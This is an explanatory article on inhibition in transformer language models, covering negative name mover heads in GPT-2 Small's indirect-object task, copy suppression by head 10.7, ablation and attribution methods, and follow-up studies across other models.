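# Copy suppression, negative heads and self-repair: ordinary inhibition in transformer language models

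## What inhibition means inside a language model

Inhibition in a language model occurs when one part lowers the output, activity or effect of another. The term describes arithmetic and implies no motive. Inhibition is common in transformers, the type of neural network behind almost every current language model. Some components lower the score of the correct next word. Others subtract what an earlier component added, or keep a later component from responding to something in the text.

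Researchers who trace why a model gave a particular answer sometimes find pathways that push in opposite directions, and sometimes describe them as competing drives. If opposing pathways are also routine in tasks where no drive is in question, such as working out who received a drink in a one-line story, then finding them is weak evidence about the model's motives.

### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

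A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. Its last step gives every token in the vocabulary (roughly 50,000 of them in GPT-2-era models) a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Lowering one token's logit by 1.5 divides that token's odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

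The model holds one long vector of numbers at each token position as it computes the logits from the input text. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and every later component adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A component "reads" from the stream when it computes something from the current vector, and "writes" to it when it adds the result. The stream has no delete operation, so a transformer can remove what one layer added only by having another layer subtract it. That alone is some reason to expect negative contributions in any trained model.

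Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to the current one. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which follow attention in each block, work on one position at a time. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research on this subject, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so researchers can study them one by one.

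Each head has two separable parts. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head attends by computing a score for each available token, and a softmax turns those scores into attention weights that sum to one. The OV (output-value) circuit determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. Many heads copy, which means their OV circuits raise the logit of whichever token they attend to. Elhage and colleagues classed 10 of the 12 heads in a small one-layer model this way. A head whose copying circuit has its sign reversed lowers the logit of whichever token it attends to.

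After the last layer comes a normalisation step. In one common version, RMSNorm, the model divides the final vector by σ, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. An unembedding matrix converts the result into logits. Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too, with one term per component (counting the embedding as a component):

logit of token i = Σ over components c of [output of c · G · W_U]ᵢ / σ

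Here G holds the gains and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Because σ depends on all the components together, removing one slightly rescales every other term. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, therefore holds σ at its value from the ordinary run so that each component's term can be read separately. Applying the same conversion to the stream partway through the model gives the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

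Heads and layers are coarse units, and one head may do unrelated jobs on different texts. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for something recognisable, such as Michael Jordan or sport in general. A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning to rebuild an activation vector from a few directions in a very large dictionary. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using features, only a few of which are active at once, and this lets researchers trace how one feature influences another. Both tools are approximations. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with transcoder features in *Circuit Tracing*, the top prediction matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts.

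### Direct effect, total effect and ablation

Suppose that three components contribute to the logit of "Mary". Component A adds +3.0, B adds +1.0 and C adds −1.5, for a logit of +2.5. Each number is that component's direct effect, the amount it adds to or subtracts from the logit when everything else stays fixed. If a researcher removes C and nothing else reacts, the logit rises to +4.0, a change of 1.5 that matches the size of C's direct effect.

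Components do react, though, because later ones take their input from a stream that earlier ones have altered. Suppose B comes after C, and removing C reduces B's output from +1.0 to +0.2. The logit is then +3.2, only 0.7 higher than before. That 0.7 is the total effect of removing C, meaning the change in the logit when all later components can respond. The table also includes a case in which the researcher removes A instead, and the output of C, which comes after A, shrinks in response.

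| Case (invented numbers) | A | B | C | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | +3.0 | +1.0 | −1.5 | +2.5 | |
| C removed, nothing reacts | +3.0 | +1.0 | 0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| C removed, B reacts | +3.0 | +0.2 | 0 | +3.2 | +0.7 |
| A removed, nothing reacts | 0 | +1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| A removed, C reacts | 0 | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −1.8 |

Someone who saw only the total effect in the last row would think A contributes 1.8 and miss that it writes 3.0. McGrath and colleagues give an extreme case in a toy model, where a later component always adds the exact negative of an earlier component's output x. The sum is always zero, so ablating the earlier component changes nothing even though its direct effect is x. Self-repair, in which later components offset the loss of an earlier one, also makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect, but by a different mechanism.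 The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect, as when McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers of their Chinchilla model. Those layers had almost no direct effect, but the final logits changed a great deal because later layers depended on the early layers' output.

Ablating a component means replacing its output, and the choice of replacement matters. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant background, so zeroing can disrupt behaviour unrelated to the one under study. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy and instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of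 reference set determines what the ablation removes. Their test sentences were of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". An average over those sentences would still carry the information that one name appears twice, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the one it produced on a different prompt, so the replacement is a value the component really takes. But the method is noisy; McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied substantially from one to the next.

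### Four senses of inhibition

Researchers use "inhibition" and "suppression" for at least four different operations, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The simplest form of inhibition is lowering a token's logit, as component C does above. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 Small that attend to "Mary", the correct answer, in the sentence about the drink and lower its logit. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a weaker case. When a negation rules out the answer "Europe", attention outputs midway through the model lower the logits of tokens such as "Europeans" and "europe". Suppression was the smaller part of that mechanism, and the same attention layers more often worked by building up the negated answer.

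A component can also cancel a vector that an earlier component wrote to the residual stream, and that vector may have no bearing on any token's logit. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, so that each neuron writes the negative of what it reads. They suggested that this might be a kind of memory management, since the stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons and heads, which makes space in it scarce. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the sequence. One component writes a direction, later components use it, a clean-up component writes its negative, and the later part of the model then reuses the direction. When the cancelled vector is a prediction of some token, cancelling it also means writing against that token's logit.

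Other components work by turning a head's attention away from a token. In the Mary-and-John sentence, the heads that Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) change the queries of the heads that copy names to the output. The copying heads then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads don't need to lower the "John" logit directly, because they act through the copying heads' QK circuits.

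Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, show how to split an attention score into positive and negative contributions from pairs of features. In one example, they asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The pairing of banana and yellow features raised attention in heads that lead to "Yes" and lowered it in heads that lead to "No", and changing yellow to red swapped the signs. The model's choice therefore involved a pair of opposing pathways. However, attention weights sum to one, so a token can also lose attention because another token gained it, without any negative contribution to its own score.

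Finally, one feature can lower another's activity. In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues build from transcoders, a feature's input is the sum of its incoming links, where each link is the source feature's activity times a weight. The feature stays at zero unless that sum passes a threshold. For example, if a feature with a threshold of 1.0 receives +2.0 and +0.7 from two features and −1.9 from another, its input is 0.8 and it stays at zero. Without the negative link, it would be active at 2.7. This kind of inhibition can therefore switch a feature off, whereas subtracting from a logit only lowers it. It is also easy to miss, because the graphs include only features that are active on the prompt and so leave out any feature that others hold at zero, along with the links that hold it there. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that attribution methods in general handle inhibition poorly.

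### What a negative sign shows

A negative number in any of these measurements shows only subtraction, and some measurements do not even show that one component acted on another. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the stream, using cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In five of seven model families, the layers wrote partly against each other, with an average similarity of about −0.2. That is far from what chance would produce, but Patrawala and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons "do not establish causality". They then varied the strength of one layer's output and found that the next layer's opposition varied with it, which does establish a causal link.

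They also interpret the opposition as one layer removing unsuitable content added by the layer before it. Showing that a layer responds to an intervention does not establish this. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) tested the interpretation by replacing the earlier layer's output with a random direction of the same size. In the six models with the clearest cancellation, the next layer damped the random direction strongly enough to account for 55% to 70% of the effect. A random direction carries no content, so that share of the opposition cannot be a rejection of content.

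Suspected suppression may also fail to appear when tested. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested a conjecture, based on patterns in the residual stream, that late MLP layers were suppressing the correct answer. If they were, replacing their outputs with those from a contrasting prompt should have produced a large negative effect at one or more of layers 28 to 35. None of these layers showed such an effect, and the paper dropped the conjecture.

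Even a well-supported inhibitory link may be simple arithmetic rather than the suppression of a competing answer. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied answers "basketball" with 65% confidence. Its basketball features have positive links to the "basketball" logit and negative links to the "football" logit, and suppressing these features had a large effect on the output. They therefore favour "basketball" partly by subtracting from the "football" logit, which they can do whether or not anything else in the model promoted "football".

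## Attention heads that write against the correct answer

The sentence about Mary and John belongs to a test called indirect object identification. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates and scored GPT-2 Small on the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. The average over 100,000 examples was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name. The model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of examples. The task is still used, for example in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods.

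GPT-2 Small's solution contains two kinds of inhibition. One selects the answer, and the model fails the task without it. The other lowers the score of the right answer after the model has found it.

### How the model finds the right name

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that carry out something close to this procedure. When they ablated all the other heads, the logit difference was still about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's.

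The computation starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads such as 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the token is a repeat. Two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, supply the same information less directly. Induction heads normally help to continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed the current one last time, so Wang and colleagues had not expected them in this role.

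Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) then act at the final token, "to", where the model produces its answer. They put about half of their attention on the second "John" and move the signal about it there. That signal enters the queries of three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which copy whatever name they attend to. On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which raises its logit.

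Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) have since recovered parts of this route with a different method. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, they split the model's weight matrices into small components without using labels from the known circuit. They found a duplicate-name component in head 3.0 and an induction component in head 5.5, both feeding head 8.6.

### Inhibition that selects the answer

The name movers would copy "John" as readily as "Mary" if they attended to it, so the choice between the names depends on the S-inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all four from the isolated circuit, its logit difference fell from about 3.1 to 0.24.

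They also worked out what these heads write. One part is a token signal, which carries the identity of the repeated name and turns the name movers away from any occurrence of it. The other is a position signal, which carries the location of the first "John" and turns the name movers away from that place whatever name stands there. To separate the two, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the order of the first two names, for example, inverts the position signal and leaves the token signal alone. The resulting logit differences were:

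| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A sum of two terms fits these results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. T is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random and inverted token signals. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. When both signals are inverted, the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it, and the model predicts "John" over "Mary" about as strongly as it had predicted "Mary" over "John".

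The signal depends on whether a name is repeated, regardless of its grammatical role. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. The S-inhibition heads then attended to the second "Mary" as well, the logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time.

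*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes the role of the S-inhibition heads as cooperative, which fits the evidence. It also found that a fast automated method that scores connections one at a time gave these heads low scores, and dropped some of them when it had to return a small circuit. A list of a model's most important parts can therefore leave out inhibition that the task needs.

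### How path patching exposed the negative heads

Wang and colleagues found the other kind of inhibition while looking for heads that act on the output. They used path patching, which measures what one head contributes along a chosen route. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and stored every head's output from both runs. They then reran the ordinary sentence, replacing one head's output with its output from the three-name version and freezing all the other heads at their ordinary values. The swap could therefore reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. This is close to a direct effect, except that the MLP layers can respond to the swap. They found the S-inhibition heads with the same method, using the name movers' queries as the destination instead of the logits.

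A head's output on the three-name sentence contains nothing that favours "Mary" over "John". If the head normally helps, replacing its ordinary output with this one should lower the logit difference, and it did for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, the logit difference rose sharply, so their ordinary outputs had been reducing it.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names much as the name movers do, but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues, who named them negative name movers, checked this in the heads' weights with a copy score. They took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix to simulate the head attending only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The score is the share of cases in which the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%. For 10.7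 and 11.10, Wang and colleagues first reversed the sign of the OV matrix, so a high score means the head lowers the logit of the name it attends to. This negative copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

The copy score, which doesn't involve a correct answer, shows that heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logits of names in general. They lower the logit of "Mary" in this task because they attend to "Mary".

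The two negative heads substantially reduce performance on the task. When Wang and colleagues removed both, the isolated circuit's logit difference rose from about 3.1 to 4.07. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, repeated the test on the whole model with eight prompt types and 128 pairs of names. Mean-ablating the two heads raised the logit difference by 2.27, while removing only the three name movers lowered it by 0.30. If these effects were additive, removing all five heads would have raised it by 1.97, but the rise was only 0.14. Removing the negative heads therefore raised the logit difference by only about 0.44 once the name movers were gone, compared with 2.27 when they were intact. With zero ablation, the rise was also much smaller when all five heads were removed. The negative heads therefore seem to act mostly on what the name movers have already written, so their effect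 depends on another part of the model having promoted the name.

### Why a model would learn such heads

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads hedge against wrong predictions. During training, the loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Raising a correct prediction from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the loss by only about 0.1. If overconfidence in another token lowers the true token's probability from 0.01 to 0.001, the loss rises by about 2.3. A head that reduces confidence in copied names would therefore raise the loss slightly on most text but reduce it a lot in the occasional case where the copied name is wrong.

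They offered this as speculation. The task itself gives little support for it, because a model that is right 99.3% of the time makes few high-loss errors for hedging to reduce. If hedging helps, it must help on other text. Wang and colleagues did find that the heads also lowered the logit of the token that came next in repeated sequences of random tokens. Erramilli makes the related point that a mechanism can improve calibration across ordinary text and still lower the score on a narrow task like this one. Later research has explained much of what head 10.7 does on ordinary text.

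### "Negative" depends on the task and the metric

GPT-2 Medium, a larger model in the same family, has a negative head that helps it answer correctly. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit in this model and found one active negative mover, head 19.1. Like the negative heads in GPT-2 Small, it writes against whatever it attends to, but it attends to the second "John" instead of "Mary", so it lowers the wrong name's logit. In their path patching, it was the most important head for the logit difference. A mostly separate set of earlier heads (16.0, 18.2 and 18.9) controls where it attends, which may be why it doesn't attend to "Mary" as the name movers do.

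Merullo and colleagues then tested this head on a second task, in which the model reads about three coloured objects and has to give the colour of one. GPT-2 Medium was right only 49.6% of the time. Head 19.1 was nearly inactive, with most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, and the three inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%. Doing the same to the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and doing both gave 93.7% with no new mistakes. This shows that more suppression can make a model more accurate if it is applied to the wrong options. But the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so it does not show that the model could have done this unaided.

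Merullo and colleagues suggest that scale may explain the difference between the two models, but later evidence counts against it as a full explanation. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the Pythia family of open models and found a helpful suppressing head even in the 160-million-parameter version, which is about the size of GPT-2 Small. That head, 8.9, puts 93% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and strongly lowers that name's logit. Replacing the head's output with an average cut the logit difference by 2.66. They found similar heads at 410 million and 1 billion parameters. However, they chose each head because removing it did the most damage, so their search could not have found heads like 10.7 that hurt the score.

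Dahiya and Blondin also looked at when the suppression develops. Early in training, Pythia 160M preferred the right name to the wrong one only 32% of the time. Some heads were already copying the repeated name to the output, while head 8.9 gave it less than 1% of its attention. When they moved the fully trained weights of head 8.9 into the early model, the average logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85. The suppression in these models therefore corrects an error that copying creates. Why copying develops first is still unknown.

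The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that a logit difference can rise either because the right answer's logit went up or because the wrong answer's went down. An ordinary name mover increases the difference by raising the correct name's logit, while head 19.1 does so by lowering the wrong name's. Distinguishing the two requires measuring each name's logit separately.

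Probability has a different weakness as a metric, in that it can miss negative heads altogether. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran GPT-2 Small on sentences altered to change the answer, restored one head's output at a time from the original sentence, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. After one alteration, the model gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03. Because probability can't fall below zero, no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Detection required a drop of about 0.027, so the method missed head 11.10, which caused a drop of 0.022. With three unrelated names, the probability was already 0.0005, and the method missed both negative heads. The logit difference has no lower limit, and using it detected both heads in each case.

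Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports a similar split in larger models. Removing the five heads that attended most to the repeated name cut accuracy by 32 points in OLMo 1B. In OLMoE, which has about 1 billion active parameters, the same removal left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These results call for caution because Xu selected heads by attention alone, which mixes heads that steer name movers with heads that lower a logit directly. Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small gives the correct name the higher logit only 57% of the time, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3% on very similar sentences.

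### What fine-tuning does to the negative heads

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 Small on this one task with 6,360 example sentences. The logit difference rose to 11.56 after three passes through the data and to 26.83 after a hundred. Negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 wrote against the correct name more strongly than before, while the name movers wrote more strongly for it. If the negative heads only got in the way, this training should have weakened them.

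Chhabra and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suspect that the heads matter to the task in a way the score doesn't measure. The explanation may also be simpler. The negative heads respond to names that other heads have promoted, so stronger name movers would make them respond more strongly, and removing that response would do little to lower the training loss while the model still strongly favors the right name.

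A second experiment supports the link between the name movers and the negative heads. Chhabra and colleagues trained the model on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark", where the repeated name is the answer. After five passes through this data, the logit difference, which still counted the once-mentioned name as correct, fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, and the negative heads suppressed it. The negative heads therefore write against the name that the name movers promote in both versions of the model. Because that name changed, the negative heads went from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

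After this training, ablating the S-inhibition heads had no significant effect, because the task no longer required turning attention away from the repeated name. When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the altered model on ordinary sentences, the original mechanisms came back.

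## Copy suppression: what negative heads do on ordinary text

Sentences about Mary, John and a drink are a narrow sample of English, and a head that lowers the right answer there could still be useful elsewhere. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) therefore studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small (also written L10H7) on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's web-page training data. They found that the head's main role is copy suppression, which means lowering a token's logit when earlier layers predict that token and it has already appeared in the text.

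### How the mechanism works

Suppose GPT-2 Small is predicting the next word after "All's fair in love and". Its earlier layers predict "love" again, since repeating a recent word is often a reasonable guess. At this point the prediction is only a component of the residual stream at "and", in the direction that the unembedding matrix converts into a high "love" logit.

Head 10.7 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends to that word, and its OV circuit writes a vector that lowers the "love" logit. The head does not raise the "war" logit, but "war" becomes more likely because softmax redistributes the probability that "love" loses. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post that accompanies the paper, that the model completes the saying with "love" when they ablate the head.

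Copy suppression happens only when earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text. The head has no occurrence to attend to if the word hasn't appeared, and its query doesn't match the word if earlier layers don't predict it. The head suppresses correct predictions as well as wrong ones. In the drink sentence, the name movers predict "Mary" and "Mary" is in the text, so head 10.7 lowers the logit of the right answer by the same steps that lower the logit of the wrong one in "love and love".

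### Evidence from ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues began with the cases in which the head helps most. They mean-ablated its effect on the output, ranked the predictions in OpenWebText by how much the loss rose, and sampled from the top 5%. These predictions account for half of the head's loss-reducing effect. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- A token from the text was among the model's ten most confident predictions at the head's input, as measured with the logit lens.
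- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions. In one, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords", and the head lowers the logit for repeating "Adobe" just before "passwords". In another, it lowers the logit for repeating "cocaine" where the text continues with "alcohol".

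This sample shows what the head does when it is most useful, and it may behave differently the rest of the time. McDougall and colleagues plotted the change in loss from ablating the head and found a distribution nearly symmetrical around zero, meaning that ablation improved almost as many predictions as it worsened. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions, and head 9.5 is harmful on the majority even though its average effect is beneficial.

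The average benefit of head 10.7 is also small. GPT-2 Small's loss on this text is about 3.03 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Ablating the head's direct path to the logits raises the loss by about 0.010, and ablating the indirect paths through later components raises it by about 0.002. Most of the head's contribution is therefore a direct subtraction from logits, which the rest of the analysis tries to explain.

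### Evidence from the head's weights

A text sample can't show how the head would treat tokens missing from it, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the head's weights on every token in the vocabulary, starting with the OV circuit. Their method resembles Wang and colleagues' copy score for names, but it records the change in every logit. They represented each token by the output of the first MLP layer, because later components in GPT-2 Small seem to use that output to identify tokens. Deleting the raw embedding from the residual stream after that layer lowers the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

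For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten, out of about 50,000, whose logits fell most, and for 98.86% it was in the most suppressed 5%. The pattern also holds in real text, where an earlier token that received more than 10% of the head's attention was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the", "their" and "to". In other cases the head suppresses the attended token, but suppresses a closely related token more. This happens when the text contains "America's private prisons" and the model might later predict "prison". In 42% of the real-text pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first. In 90% of those, the most suppressed token was another form of the same word, differing in number, capitalisation, verb ending or a leading space. The vectors for such pairs have an average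 cosine similarity of 0.52, but McDougall and colleagues argue that this similarity doesn't fully explain the effect. They suggest that the head suppresses a word together with its variants.

McDougall and colleagues tested the QK circuit differently, because copy suppression requires the head to attend to whatever token the model is predicting. They gave the head a query made from one token's unembedding vector, which is how a confident prediction of that token would appear in the residual stream, and computed the attention score for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of the tokens used as the query, that same token scored highest.

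That figure could have a trivial explanation. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, so the head might attend to any token that resembles the one at the current position, whether or not the model predicts it. To check this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the query with the representation of a token that the model has just read, and the match became much weaker. Duplicate-token heads such as 3.0, which find repeats of the current token, show the opposite pattern. Head 10.7 therefore responds more to predicted tokens than to tokens already read.

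### What the 76.9% figure measures

Both weight tests use artificial inputs, so McDougall and colleagues next tested how much of the head's real effect copy suppression can reproduce. They designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, it keeps the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly there, and replaces the rest with averages. From what remains, it keeps only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token. In the "love and war" example, the head can then only lower the logit of "love".

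They compared the model's predictions with and without this restriction using the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

P is the ordinary model's distribution over next tokens and Q is the distribution after the ablation. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

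share explained = 1 − (average D with only copy suppression kept) / (average D with the head's direct effect mean-ablated)

The measured share was 76.9%, about what it would be if mean ablation moved the predictions by 0.100 on average and the restricted head moved them by 0.023. The share was higher where the head matters more, reaching 88.1% in the 1% of predictions that mean ablation changed most.

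Restricting only where the head reads from preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%. Most of the unexplained effect therefore comes from what the head writes. Some of it probably comes from suppressing word variants, because the ablation lets the head suppress "prisons" but removes any further suppression of "prison".

KL divergence favours copy suppression because it gives most weight to tokens that already have a high probability, which are the tokens copy suppression acts on. If the head changes the logit of an unlikely token that turns out to be correct, the loss can change a lot while the divergence hardly moves. When McDougall and colleagues measured the loss instead, copy suppression explained 82% of the head's net benefit, in which gains and losses cancel, but only 45% of its absolute effect, which averages the size of the change on each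 token.

The test is also less specific than the headline number makes it seem. Copy suppression explains more of head 10.7 than of any other late head in GPT-2 Small, but the restrictions on reading and writing, applied separately, each preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so a high score under only one of them would not identify a copy-suppressing head.

The largest gap is in explaining why the head attends where it does. The ablation takes the head's attention weights from the ordinary run and only filters them. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the part of the residual stream that points along each candidate token's unembedding vector. This preserved only 25% of the head's effect, though it should have made little difference if the prediction alone controlled the head's attention. Including word variants and fitting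 two numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%.

Something else in the stream therefore helps determine where the head attends, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents. On the drink sentences, this other signal comes from the name movers, the same heads that write the prediction. The two signals also tend to matter on the same prompts, so the head probably doesn't have a separate job unrelated to copying. In their post, McDougall and colleagues write that they long believed the prediction was the main input to the query because they had only run experiments that made it look that way.

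Attention is hard to explain fully even for better-understood heads. In a replication note printed with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing an induction head's attention scores with a simple rule in a two-layer model. Under this rule, the head attended to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token, or to the first token if there was no earlier occurrence. This recovered about 65% of the increase in loss that ablating the head would have caused, and allowing for longer matches recovered another 10%.

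### Anti-induction heads and false statements

Copy suppression may also explain anti-induction heads, which researchers had found in larger models and described separately. When a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack", an induction head attends to the earlier "Obama" and raises its logit. An anti-induction head attends to the same "Obama" and lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues suspected that the anti-induction head is responding to the induction heads' prediction of "Obama", a word already in the text, and suppressing it like any other copied prediction, rather than detecting the repeated phrase itself.

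To test this, they scored heads in several model families on how much each lowered the logit of the next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, and how much it lowered the logit of the correct name in the drink sentences. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 scored highest on both in GPT-2 Small. Random sequences contain no givers or recipients, so whatever lowers logits on both tasks can't depend on working out who received the drink. The correlation is weaker evidence that every anti-induction head works by copy suppression, because it leaves out heads that scored positively on only one task.

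Prompts containing false statements give a sharper test of how to describe these heads. Given "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", GPT-2 Small usually repeats "Indonesian". Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which earlier researchers had called factual recall heads, suppress that answer. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) multiplied the attention that the two heads gave to the false word in 10,000 such prompts. The model gave the true answer on 412 prompts with ordinary attention, 5,032 when attention was multiplied by five, and 5,274 when it was multiplied by ten. Strengthening randomly chosen heads in the same layers had no such effect.

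Strengthening these heads also makes the model less likely to repeat true statements, so they don't select specifically against falsehoods. Campregher and colleagues showed this by replacing the false statements with true ones, so that the model only had to repeat a fact it had just read. As they increased the heads' attention, the share of true answers fell steadily, to below 70% at ten times the original level. Three heads in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model behaved in much the same way. When that model stopped giving the true answer, it mostly produced "the" or "also".

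The heads also don't supply the true answer that replaces the false one. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was part of the subject, as when a product's name includes its maker's. With attention at ten times its usual strength, the model gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. Suppressing one copied word often just let the model copy a different one.

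These heads would seem to promote truth if tested only on the false statements, just as they seemed to oppose the right answer when tested only on the drink sentences. Both impressions come from the choice of prompts. Copy suppression explains both sets of results without assuming that the heads have any information about which answer is correct.

### Other models

Copy suppression also occurs outside GPT-2 Small, but the evidence is weaker in larger models. McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that wrote most strongly against the correct name in the drink task. They also found copy-suppressing heads in the Pythia models, though with weaker effects. Pythia's developers trained these models without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so copy suppression can't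 be only a side effect of learning to cope with missing parts.

The conference version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to Meta's Llama-2. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models both contain heads that suppress copied tokens on ordinary text. The strongest are 26.28 in the smaller model and 30.24 in the larger one, but their direct effects are much smaller than those of the GPT-2 heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the suppression among them. Some of the Llama-2 heads suppress copies on ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences, which suggests narrower roles. On the drink sentences, McDougall and colleagues found no clear division between heads that promote the name and heads that suppress it, so the GPT-2 Small account of that task doesn't apply to Llama-2.

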